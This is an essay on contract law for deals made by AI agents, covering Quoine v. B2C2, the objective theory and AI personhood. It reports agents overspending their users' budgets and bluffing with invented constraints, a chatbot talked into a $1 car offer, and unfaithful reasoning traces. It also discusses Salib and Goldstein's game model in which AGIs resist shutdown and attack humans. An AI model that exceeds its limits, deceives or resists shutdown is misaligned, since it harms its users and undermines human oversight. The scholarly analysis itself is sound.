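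The more often AI agents break their limits, the harder it is for a user to say that she did not knowingly take the risk. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which AI agents shopping for a phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget 10% of the time. The paper itself reports lower overall rates for most of the models it tested. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and real estate. They gave each buyer a budget and told it to reject any deal above it. GPT-4o-mini broke the budget least often, in 0.36% of cases, and o3, the best negotiator, did so in 2.73%. The highest rate was 11.76%, for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model and the only one above 10% overall.

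Models overspent only when the budget was below the retail price. Some of these budgets were below even the seller's own cost, so the agent should have walked away. The overspending could be large. In a second article, Gilbert + Tobin mention a buyer agent that paid $900 for a phone on a $500 budget.

Those models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, but the problem has not disappeared. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), 85% of outputs from 22 configurations of shopping agents complied with a stated spending cap. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports on simulated economic tasks, some with a limit on the size of a position, which differs from a shopping budget. In one of the three settings, GPT-5.4 broke that limit in 2% of the runs in which it acted, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in 92%. In another setting, none of the eight models broke it. The risk therefore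 depends heavily on the model and the task setup, both of which the firm controls.

### When the seller should have noticed

The firm has a much stronger case if its AI agent wrote early in the exchange that it had only $1,000 to spend. A seller who reads that and then accepts an order for $10,000 has reason to know of a mistake, which satisfies section 153. The seller also cannot rely on apparent authority, because she cannot reasonably believe the agent has authority that she knows it lacks. A court would probably let the firm refuse the order, and the firm would then have to buy its 100 widgets under a new contract. If the seller knew only that the firm had ordered 100 a month for the past year, the case would be closer, since a larger order could mean that the firm's business had grown.

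Sellers may often learn a buyer's limit from the buyer's own AI agent. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, many buyer agents revealed their budgets despite being told not to unless necessary. Seller agents then set their prices at the disclosed budget, even when it was above the retail price. Disclosure weakens the user's bargaining position, but it would help her in court if her agent later exceeded the budget.

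An article in Fortune (2026) argues for a more dependable method. The company providing the AI agent would keep the user's approved rule in a digitally signed record, and the retailer would check each proposed purchase against it at checkout. A retailer who had that record and sold 1,000 widgets anyway could hardly deny having reason to know that the user did not want them. It is less clear what should happen if the retailer never checks the record. If such checks become common, courts may expect a reasonable seller to make them.

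Under article 8 of the Model Law, an optional provision, the seller cannot rely on an automated action if the firm could not reasonably have expected the action and the seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm did not expect it. The message about the $1,000 should meet the second condition. The first is harder to meet because, as Gilbert + Tobin point out, AI can be expected to act unexpectedly. But UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law applies the test to the particular action and its circumstances, so a firm may know that its AI agent makes occasional errors and still have no reason to expect a tenfold order.

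Article 8 covers programming faults, transmission faults, interference by outsiders, and software that works as designed but produces an unexpected result. It could therefore help a user if a hostile web page misled their AI agent and the seller had reason to notice. It does not cover a person's typing mistakes. Unlike with section 10(2) of UETA, the parties can agree to exclude it, so a seller may remove the protection in its standard terms. The provision is optional because some who worked on the text thought existing law was sufficient and feared that a special rule would interfere with national doctrines of mistake.

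Some offers are too good for anyone to believe. In late 2023 Chris Bakke got the chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website to agree to sell him a 2024 Tahoe for $1. He had first told it to describe its replies as legally binding offers, with "no takesies backsies". No court ruled on the exchange, but Bakke would probably have lost even without the law of mistake, because a reasonable person who had dictated the chatbot's answer would not have thought the dealer was agreeing to anything. The widget order is harder to dismiss, because 1,000 widgets at full price is an ordinary purchase.

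### Quoine v. B2C2

If the seller also uses software, no person may have seen the message about the $1,000. A court then has to decide whose knowledge counts. The leading decision is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), from the Singapore Court of Appeal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform and also placed most of the standing offers that kept its market active. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing orders, and the offers on the platform dwindled over the next six days.

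On April 19 the platform calculated that two customers who had borrowed the currency Ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software had too few market prices to work from and so used a preset price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether, when the going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,092 Bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price.

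Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible, and Quoine answered that the two customers had bought by mistake. Four of the five judges rejected this defence. They held that the customers had been wrong about how the platform would behave, not about a term of the contract, a distinction they took from *Smith v. Hughes*. They added that B2C2 in any case lacked the knowledge the defence requires. In Singapore, a unilateral mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. If the other party did not know but ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

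Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the majority considered what Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed the software, knew from the time he programmed it until the trades took place. They asked whether he had set the price with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and had meant to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and the majority saw no reason to disagree.

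Lord Mance, dissenting, thought that anyone looking at the trades would have known at once that something had broken. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and would have let Quoine undo the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority had rejected a similar test as wholly artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without a final human check of the terms. Certainty also matters on an exchange, where goods are resold quickly. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the Bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that a court could refuse to undo a trade where doing so would harm an innocent later buyer.

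The case was easier than one about an AI agent because the software was deterministic, so the judges could trace the strange price to Boonen's decision to program it in. Nobody makes a comparable decision for an AI agent. The developer who trained the model does not know about the widget sale, and the seller may have told the agent only to get good prices. The trial judge expected the law to develop to deal with a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

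The majority also counted the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", which would allow a court to consider what the seller who deployed the AI agent knew. But if only human knowledge counts, a seller whose AI agent received the message about the $1,000 knew nothing of it unless an employee read the exchange, so sellers would benefit from not looking. Mance's test avoids this problem, and article 8 is closer to his approach because a seller can lose by failing to know what it reasonably should have known. UNCITRAL considered a more general rule that would have determined a user's state of mind from the design of the system and the circumstances of its use, but left the matter to judges. The majority's approach has advantages on a fast exchange, but Mance's seems better for widgets and hotel rooms.

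### The firm keeps the goods

In the earlier example where the seller knew of the $1,000 limit, the firm could have refused the order. But if the firm's warehouse manager notices the extra widgets, tells the purchasing department, and with its approval uses 400 of them over the next two months, the firm will probably have to pay for all 1,000. Under agency law, the firm has ratified the order, and a principal cannot ratify only part of a deal. If the AI agent is a tool, there is no unauthorized act to ratify, but the result is much the same. A party who keeps using the goods after discovering a mistake can lose the right to undo the contract, and a buyer who accepts goods owes the contract price for them.

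Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, which is difficult to establish when software makes deals faster than anyone reads them. In *Agentic...Zombies?*, Hoffman describes a hypothetical from a paper he wrote with Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association. Over a weekend, a company's purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause requiring the company to cover certain supplier losses. On Monday, the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. Hoffman argues that the company may have ratified the clause, and that the rule against willful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, counts against a defence of "I didn't know".

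One ordinary Monday seems weak evidence of deliberate ignorance, since the staff knew about the goods but not the clause. The argument would be much stronger if the company had kept buying after the first supplier invoked the clause, or had chosen not to open a report of the new terms. But the suppliers may not need ratification. If the orders were the company's own acts, it accepted the clause on Saturday, like a person who signs a contract without reading it. It would then have to plead mistake against hundreds of suppliers, some of whom may have had reason to notice the error while others had none.

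The company might try to recover its losses from the businesses behind the software. Hoffman warns that a single failed transaction could draw the platform, the model provider and the payment processor, among others, into a dispute, and that claims between them could go on for years if nobody has allocated the risk in advance. He notes that AI providers' terms disclaim all warranties and any responsibility for the accuracy of outputs, so a user may recover little.

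It can also be hard to prove what two AI agents agreed. The evidence may include published terms, negotiated changes, logs and platform settings, and Hoffman observes that there is no standard way to tell which of these is the final agreement. He attributes this to the lack of a record-keeping protocol designed in advance. The signed record proposed in Fortune would partly fill this gap by showing what the user had approved and letting the retailer log the rule it had applied. For the widget order, it could prove the limit of 100 and that the seller had access to it. It would be less useful to the company with 12,000 purchases, unless the record included a rule about indemnity clauses.

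## Whether a contract needs someone who intends it

When a company's AI agent buys widgets overnight from a supplier's AI agent, nobody has that purchase in mind at the time. American statutes allow a contract to form anyway. Scholars disagree about whether this is an ordinary use of the objective theory of contract or a sign that the theory, strictly stated, is wrong. The dispute matters in practice because the statutes do not settle what the terms of such a contract mean or whether software could ever be a party to one.

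### The view that minds never mattered

Mik (2025), in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts*, complains that legal scholars keep reviving the theory that contracts made by programs are invalid because programs have no mental states. Mik also rejects attempts to defend the validity of these contracts by attributing an "artificial" intention to software. Both approaches depend on a mental state that contract law does not require at the moment of formation. If a supplier's system sends the message "1,000 widgets at $10, accepted", the buyer may rely on it whether a simple script or a language model produced it.

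Gervais and Nay (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The Phantom Agent* from the purpose of intent in contract law, which is to distinguish enforceable commitments from social arrangements. Courts draw that distinction using outward signs. Whatever produces the words of acceptance therefore does not need a mind, as long as the words can be attributed to a party who can bear the obligation.

They also had two AI agents negotiate a software licence 100 times. The buyer's agent was told to cut the cost and secure the source code, and the seller's agent was told to raise revenue and protect intellectual property. Neither had a template. Every session ended in agreement, with terms that appeared in neither side's instructions. The agents also bluffed, inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints. Gervais and Nay infer that a user who delegates this much discretion should bear the risk of how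 the agent exercises it, as a principal does with a human negotiator. The experiment is good evidence that deals can go well beyond what users specified. But it cannot show who should bear the risk, and a user could cite the same results to argue that they never agreed to the terms.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin assume that current AI programs lack human-like intentions. They propose that the law either presume that these programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions or hold the people who use them to an objective standard, such as reasonable care. Their main examples are defamation and copyright, but they also apply the principle to contracts. They argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce a person's duties, so a user may not object that she did not know what her AI agent was doing. *Using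 Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticizes them for implying that software is a legal agent because it acts like one. Ayres and Balkin's rule for contracts would work equally well if the software were legally a tool.

These writers explain convincingly why a user cannot escape a deal by arguing that her software has no mind. But Gervais and Nay go too far in writing that contract law has never treated intent as an inner mental state. As Hoffman points out in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, even in *Lucy v. Zehmer* the buyer had to believe that the deal was real. Ooi also takes the other party's state of mind into account in *Contracts Formed by Software*, proposing that users be bound by what their software represents unless the other party knows of a mistake. When the other party also trades through software, however, no person on that side knows or believes anything about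 the deal when it is made.

These accounts all assume a person or company behind the software. Linarelli (2019), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, asks whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across most tasks, could itself be a contracting party. He compares the objective theory to the Turing test, which a machine passes if an interrogator exchanging text with it and a human cannot reliably tell them apart. Both rely on outward performance. He concludes that contract law needs only "weak" AI, which acts as if it thinks and intends, and that the law can leave open whether the AI really does.

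The comparison skips the question of whether an AI can be a party to a contract. A court applying the objective theory already has parties before it. The judges in *Lucy v. Zehmer* asked what Zehmer's note conveyed to Lucy, and took for granted that Zehmer could own and sell a farm. Linarelli acknowledges the objection that contract law presupposes legal persons, and part of his answer concerns how engineers should design an AGI. Nancy Kim's review for Jotwell emphasizes his condition that an AGI think enough like a human to cooperate with humans, and his warning that one with alien values might do harm. Kim adds that some would say the law already took this risk when it let corporations make contracts.

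### Toomey's zombies

Toomey accepts that software can behave exactly like a person who is agreeing, and uses this to attack the strict objective theory. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. Toomey's zombies are two language models, one of which offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 while the other replies that it is a deal. As Hoffman sets out the argument, a reasonable onlooker would say they had agreed. If outward signs are all that count, the models have a contract and the state should enforce it, a conclusion Toomey calls "rather profoundly out to lunch".

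The first reason is that the words may mean nothing. Some philosophers hold that words mean whatever the speaker is trying to communicate, and Toomey thinks a language model is not trying to communicate anything. Others hold that a well-formed sentence has a literal meaning whoever produces it. Toomey replies that even they require an intentional source before the words count as communication. A sentence that clouds happened to spell out would not count, because nobody would have said it.

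This half of the argument is weaker, because clouds form letters by accident, while a firm installs an AI sales agent so that customers will read its messages and act on them. Passengers learn from a station's departure board when their train leaves, although no employee composes each line. Toomey's point holds only for models that nobody has set up to produce messages for people to act on.

Toomey's second reason is that nothing justifies enforcing the deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* says that leading accounts of contract include enforcing the moral duty to keep promises, enforcing a duty not to harm others, and promoting efficient investment and exchange. Toomey considers similar justifications, including personal autonomy and protection for those who rely on a promise, and argues that each depends on the mental states of persons. A language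 model, for example, is not disappointed when the widgets fail to arrive. If the strict theory requires courts to enforce a deal without any justification, it is false.

That is a good argument against the theory that appearances are sufficient, but courts do not apply that theory. Neither model believes there is a deal, and Solan's table shows that courts find no contract in that situation. The models also own no widgets and have no money. A defender of the objective theory could say that the deal fails for lack of parties, regardless of intention. Toomey could answer that the defender must then explain why the law recognizes some entities as parties and not others.

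Toomey replaces the strict theory with Solan's view that the objective theory serves to find out what people actually agreed. People usually use words in their ordinary sense, so a court that reads the words that way will usually identify the real agreement. The court also avoids relying on a party who has a strong reason to lie about a secret reservation.

Solan needs a further principle for cases where the speaker did not intend to promise. Under what he calls "formation estoppel", a person may not deny having promised if their words reasonably sound like a promise and the other party actually takes them as one. Unlike the better-known doctrine of promissory estoppel, this applies even if the other party has not acted on the promise.

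This second principle matters most with AI agents. A user whose agent orders 1,000 widgets can often prove from her saved instructions that she wanted only 100, so the court need not worry that she is lying about her intent. She is still bound, because the seller reasonably believed the order. If the objective theory were only a rule of evidence, her proof would release her.

Solan's theory might still reduce what the user owes. Courts usually award expectation damages for breach, which put the other side in the position it would have been in had the contract been performed. Solan considers this too generous when someone commits herself by accident and notices before the other side has relied on it much. A user who cancels a mistaken order within minutes might then owe the seller very little, whereas ordinary contract law could give the seller its lost profit.

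### Hoffman's replies and three test cases

Hoffman largely agrees with Toomey about the theory, but thinks courts will not see cases between two unattached models. He first replies that legislatures have already acted through section 14 of UETA, so a philosophical case against enforcing contracts made by electronic agents amounts to saying that 49 state legislatures were wrong. Toomey calls the statutory attribution fictional and says the fiction needs its own justification. Hoffman answers that the fiction is useful because it identifies which human is responsible.

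His other replies offer more justification. A supplier who has shipped the goods relied on the order, and it would be expensive for courts to search for a "real agreement" behind every automated purchase. Users would also take advantage of a "my agent did it, not me" defence, since they could deploy AI agents more aggressively, keep the good deals and disown the bad ones. Hoffman sees the disclaimers in AI providers' terms as a sign of how firms would behave.

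Toomey could concede that the statutes establish what the law is and still ask whether it makes sense. Reliance and opportunism give reasons for enforcement, but those reasons concern people, so Toomey could accept them and still maintain that contracts exist for the sake of beings with minds. The remaining dispute is whether a user's general decision to let software trade is enough to support each trade the software makes.

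Three cases show how the positions differ. In the first, two models exchange offer and acceptance in a test, with no user behind either. They have no contract under any of these accounts of present law. Gervais and Nay would have nobody to attribute the words to, and section 14 refers to electronic agents "of the parties".

Nobody in the debate disputes that people can agree in advance to be bound by a program's output. Linarelli describes Fizzy, flight-delay insurance sold by the French insurer AXA, in which code sent compensation automatically if a flight was more than two hours late. The passenger and the insurer had agreed to the terms, and the program only determined whether a payment was due. Toomey treats arrangements like this as incorporation by reference. The court enforces the agreement between the people, and the program supplies a detail, much as a valuer might fix the price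 in a sale of land.

The hard case is a user who authorized the AI agent but not the deal. In Hoffman's example, a company's purchasing agent accepted an indemnity clause in 12,000 weekend transactions. The company wanted supplies, but it had not agreed with the suppliers beforehand to accept whatever terms their programs produced. Toomey assumes that incorporation by reference can cover real automated trading, and Hoffman objects that Toomey stipulates this without arguing for it. Gervais and Nay would hold the company to the clause because it delegated the discretion to its agent.

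Formation estoppel would lead to the same result once the suppliers' staff read the orders on Monday and reasonably believed them. It is harder to apply to the early hours of Sunday, when an order existed but no human on either side knew of it. If a supplier saw the market price rise and withdrew before anyone at the buyer had looked, the supplier could argue that nobody had yet understood it to be promising anything. Section 14 allows a contract to exist from the moment the programs agree. That rule seems better for this interval, because both companies installed the software so that they could rely on deals made while the office was closed.

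Lingwall and Hyde (2025), in *Pure Imagination*, would take some AI-made agreements out of contract law. They measure "contractual distance", which concerns how much the parties rationally and actually agreed, and "contractual entropy", which is how legally and factually uncertain the deal is. They argue that when both are high, tort law may deal with the agreement better than traditional contract doctrine.

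The choice between contract and tort would affect the remedy. In contract, the supplier of 1,000 unwanted widgets could claim the profit it expected. In tort, it would normally recover only the losses that the buyer's carelessness caused, such as the cost of shipping. The smaller award seems fair when neither company could have foreseen the terms. But tort claims are uncertain, since a supplier would usually have to prove carelessness, and courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. A supplier will also find it hard to price its goods if it doesn't know until trial whether it has a contract.

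### What an ambiguous deal means

Even if everyone accepts that the company is bound, the parties may disagree about what it is bound to. Suppose two AI agents agree on delivery "by the end of the quarter", but the buyer follows the calendar year and the seller's financial year ends in July. When words can be read both ways, Hoffman notes, courts sometimes ask what the particular parties understood, and may hear testimony from the person who drafted the clause. Here, a language model drafted it. If the court can't settle the meaning from what the parties understood, it can read the clause against the side that wrote it, or find that there was no contract.

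Lawyers may hope to find the answer in the AI agent's logs, which Hoffman says might contain two kinds of record. A provenance record shows what instructions the agent received, what it had authority to do, which tools it used and what it committed to. Companies building payment and shopping systems have made substantial progress toward providing one. A fidelity record would be a trustworthy account of why the agent acted as it did, but Hoffman doubts that one exists for most current models.

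Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer. Hoffman cites Anthropic's 2025 research, in which researchers planted cues that changed a model's answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Questioning the agent later is no more reliable, because it composes a new explanation each time, which may differ from the last. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, by contrast, the judges could work from a fixed program and its designer's intentions.

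Hoffman drafts a contract clause in which the parties agree that no prompt, log or reasoning trace may be used to interpret their deal, with exceptions for matters such as fraud and disputes about the agent's authority. Excluding reasoning traces is sensible, but the clause also excludes useful evidence. A buyer's instruction of "delivery by December 31", for example, is a written record of what a person meant, made before any dispute arose. A court trying to discover the parties' understanding should prefer that instruction to anything the model wrote about its own reasons.

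Hoffman fears that without such evidence, disputes like *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, which involved two ships called *Peerless*, could become common. Human traders share customs and past dealings that help settle what a word means, but two AI agents may have neither if they have never dealt with each other and their users gave only loose instructions.

Another approach is to infer the missing meaning from the rest of the document. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well this works by hiding one clause in each of three real agreements, for a musician's booking, a law firm's fee and a supply of plastic bottles. They then described a dispute that the hidden clause would settle and asked readers to choose the right outcome from four options. In the booking agreement, for example, the hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the show was cancelled,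 unless the agency had been grossly negligent.

The 465 lay readers were right 55% of the time and the 48 lawyers and judges 59%, compared with 25% for guessing. Six language models averaged 88.3%. When a second question tested the details of the hidden clause, the models answered both questions correctly 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for the human readers. On the bottle contract, 84 model runs answered the first question correctly, but all 84 got the price wrong.

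Arbel and Hoffman also tested whether the models' answers came from the contract text or from prior knowledge. Accuracy fell to 60% when they rewrote each agreement to favour the opposite side, and to 68% when they gave the models only the title. The text therefore mattered, but the models could often answer correctly without it. In a further set of 119 recent commercial contracts, the models recovered 87% of the hidden clauses. They were correct about 94% of the time when the clause followed the usual market or legal rule and about 60% of the time when it reversed that rule.

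That last difference is the main reason for caution in court, since parties may litigate because their deal was unusual. The researchers also created the gaps by hiding clauses the parties had written. They acknowledge that gaps that lead to lawsuits may be harder to fill, because these can involve events nobody foresaw or points the parties chose not to settle.

Arbel and Hoffman's method works because the clauses of a negotiated contract depend on one another. For instance, a party that accepts more risk may get a better price. If AI agents copy standard clauses without making such trades, the rest of the contract will be weaker evidence of what a missing clause would have been. Another model might still predict the clause very accurately, because it and the agents learned from similar documents. But its prediction would show what AI agents usually write, which could differ from what either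 user wanted.

### AI systems as contracting parties

In all these disputes, a person or company ends up with the obligation. AI systems cannot currently take on obligations themselves, because the law treats them as property, not as legal persons. They can neither owe a debt nor sue to collect one. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, still expects AI agents to have practical uses for contracts and courts, such as buying market data and demanding a refund if the data never arrives.

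Company law partly avoids this problem. Gervais and Nay observe that, under the laws of several American states, an AI system can operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company can then own property and make contracts, but the company is the party to those contracts, and the software only runs it.

Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) distinguishes two grounds for going further and making AI systems legal persons. The inherent ground is that an entity has moral worth that the law ought to recognize. The instrumental ground is that personhood would be useful, as it is for corporations, which are legal persons even though they are not thought to be capable of suffering.

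In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make an instrumental argument about human survival. They expect AGIs to have goals that differ from ours by default. On their account, the owners of such systems will want to shut them down or reprogram them, and the systems will have reason to resist. They model this conflict as a game with illustrative payoffs.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
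|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by attacking whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and receive 1,000 each, although they would have received 3,000 each if they had left each other alone. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be shut down.

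In the model, giving an AI system a right not to be deleted can make it prefer obedience, but only under some payoffs. The right transfers value from humans to the AI, and with the payoffs above a transfer of 1,500 can be enough. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to give up attacking, and humans would then keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a right that takes so much value from them.

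Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs such as theft. A contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other would be useless, because the victims of a breach would not survive to sue. The contracts they have in mind are ordinary bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each trade makes both sides better off, and the prospect of many more makes peace more valuable to them than victory.

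*The Phantom Agent* opposes personhood for AI systems because attributing their actions to humans already works in practice and keeps humans responsible. This argument is persuasive for an AI agent buying widgets for a firm, but not for the AI in Salib and Goldstein's case, which pursues goals that no user gave it.

Toomey's challenge applies more directly, because if an AI has no mental states, there would seem to be no reason on its side to enforce a contract with it. Salib and Goldstein answer that their argument doesn't depend on consciousness, only on AI systems responding rationally to incentives. On their argument, courts would enforce promises to an AI because doing so makes people safer and richer. This is a better answer than Linarelli's comparison with the Turing test, because it gives a reason for enforcement that doesn't depend on how convincing the AI sounds.

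Salib and Goldstein accept that contract rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still occur. Their argument also requires humans to have something worth buying. They rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that even a party who is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to others and spending its time on more valuable ones. This shows that trade can benefit both sides, but not that an AI would gain more from trading with humans than from taking their land, energy and computers. If AI systems become powerful enough to take these without much risk or effort, a right to sue for breach of contract will give them little reason to hold back.
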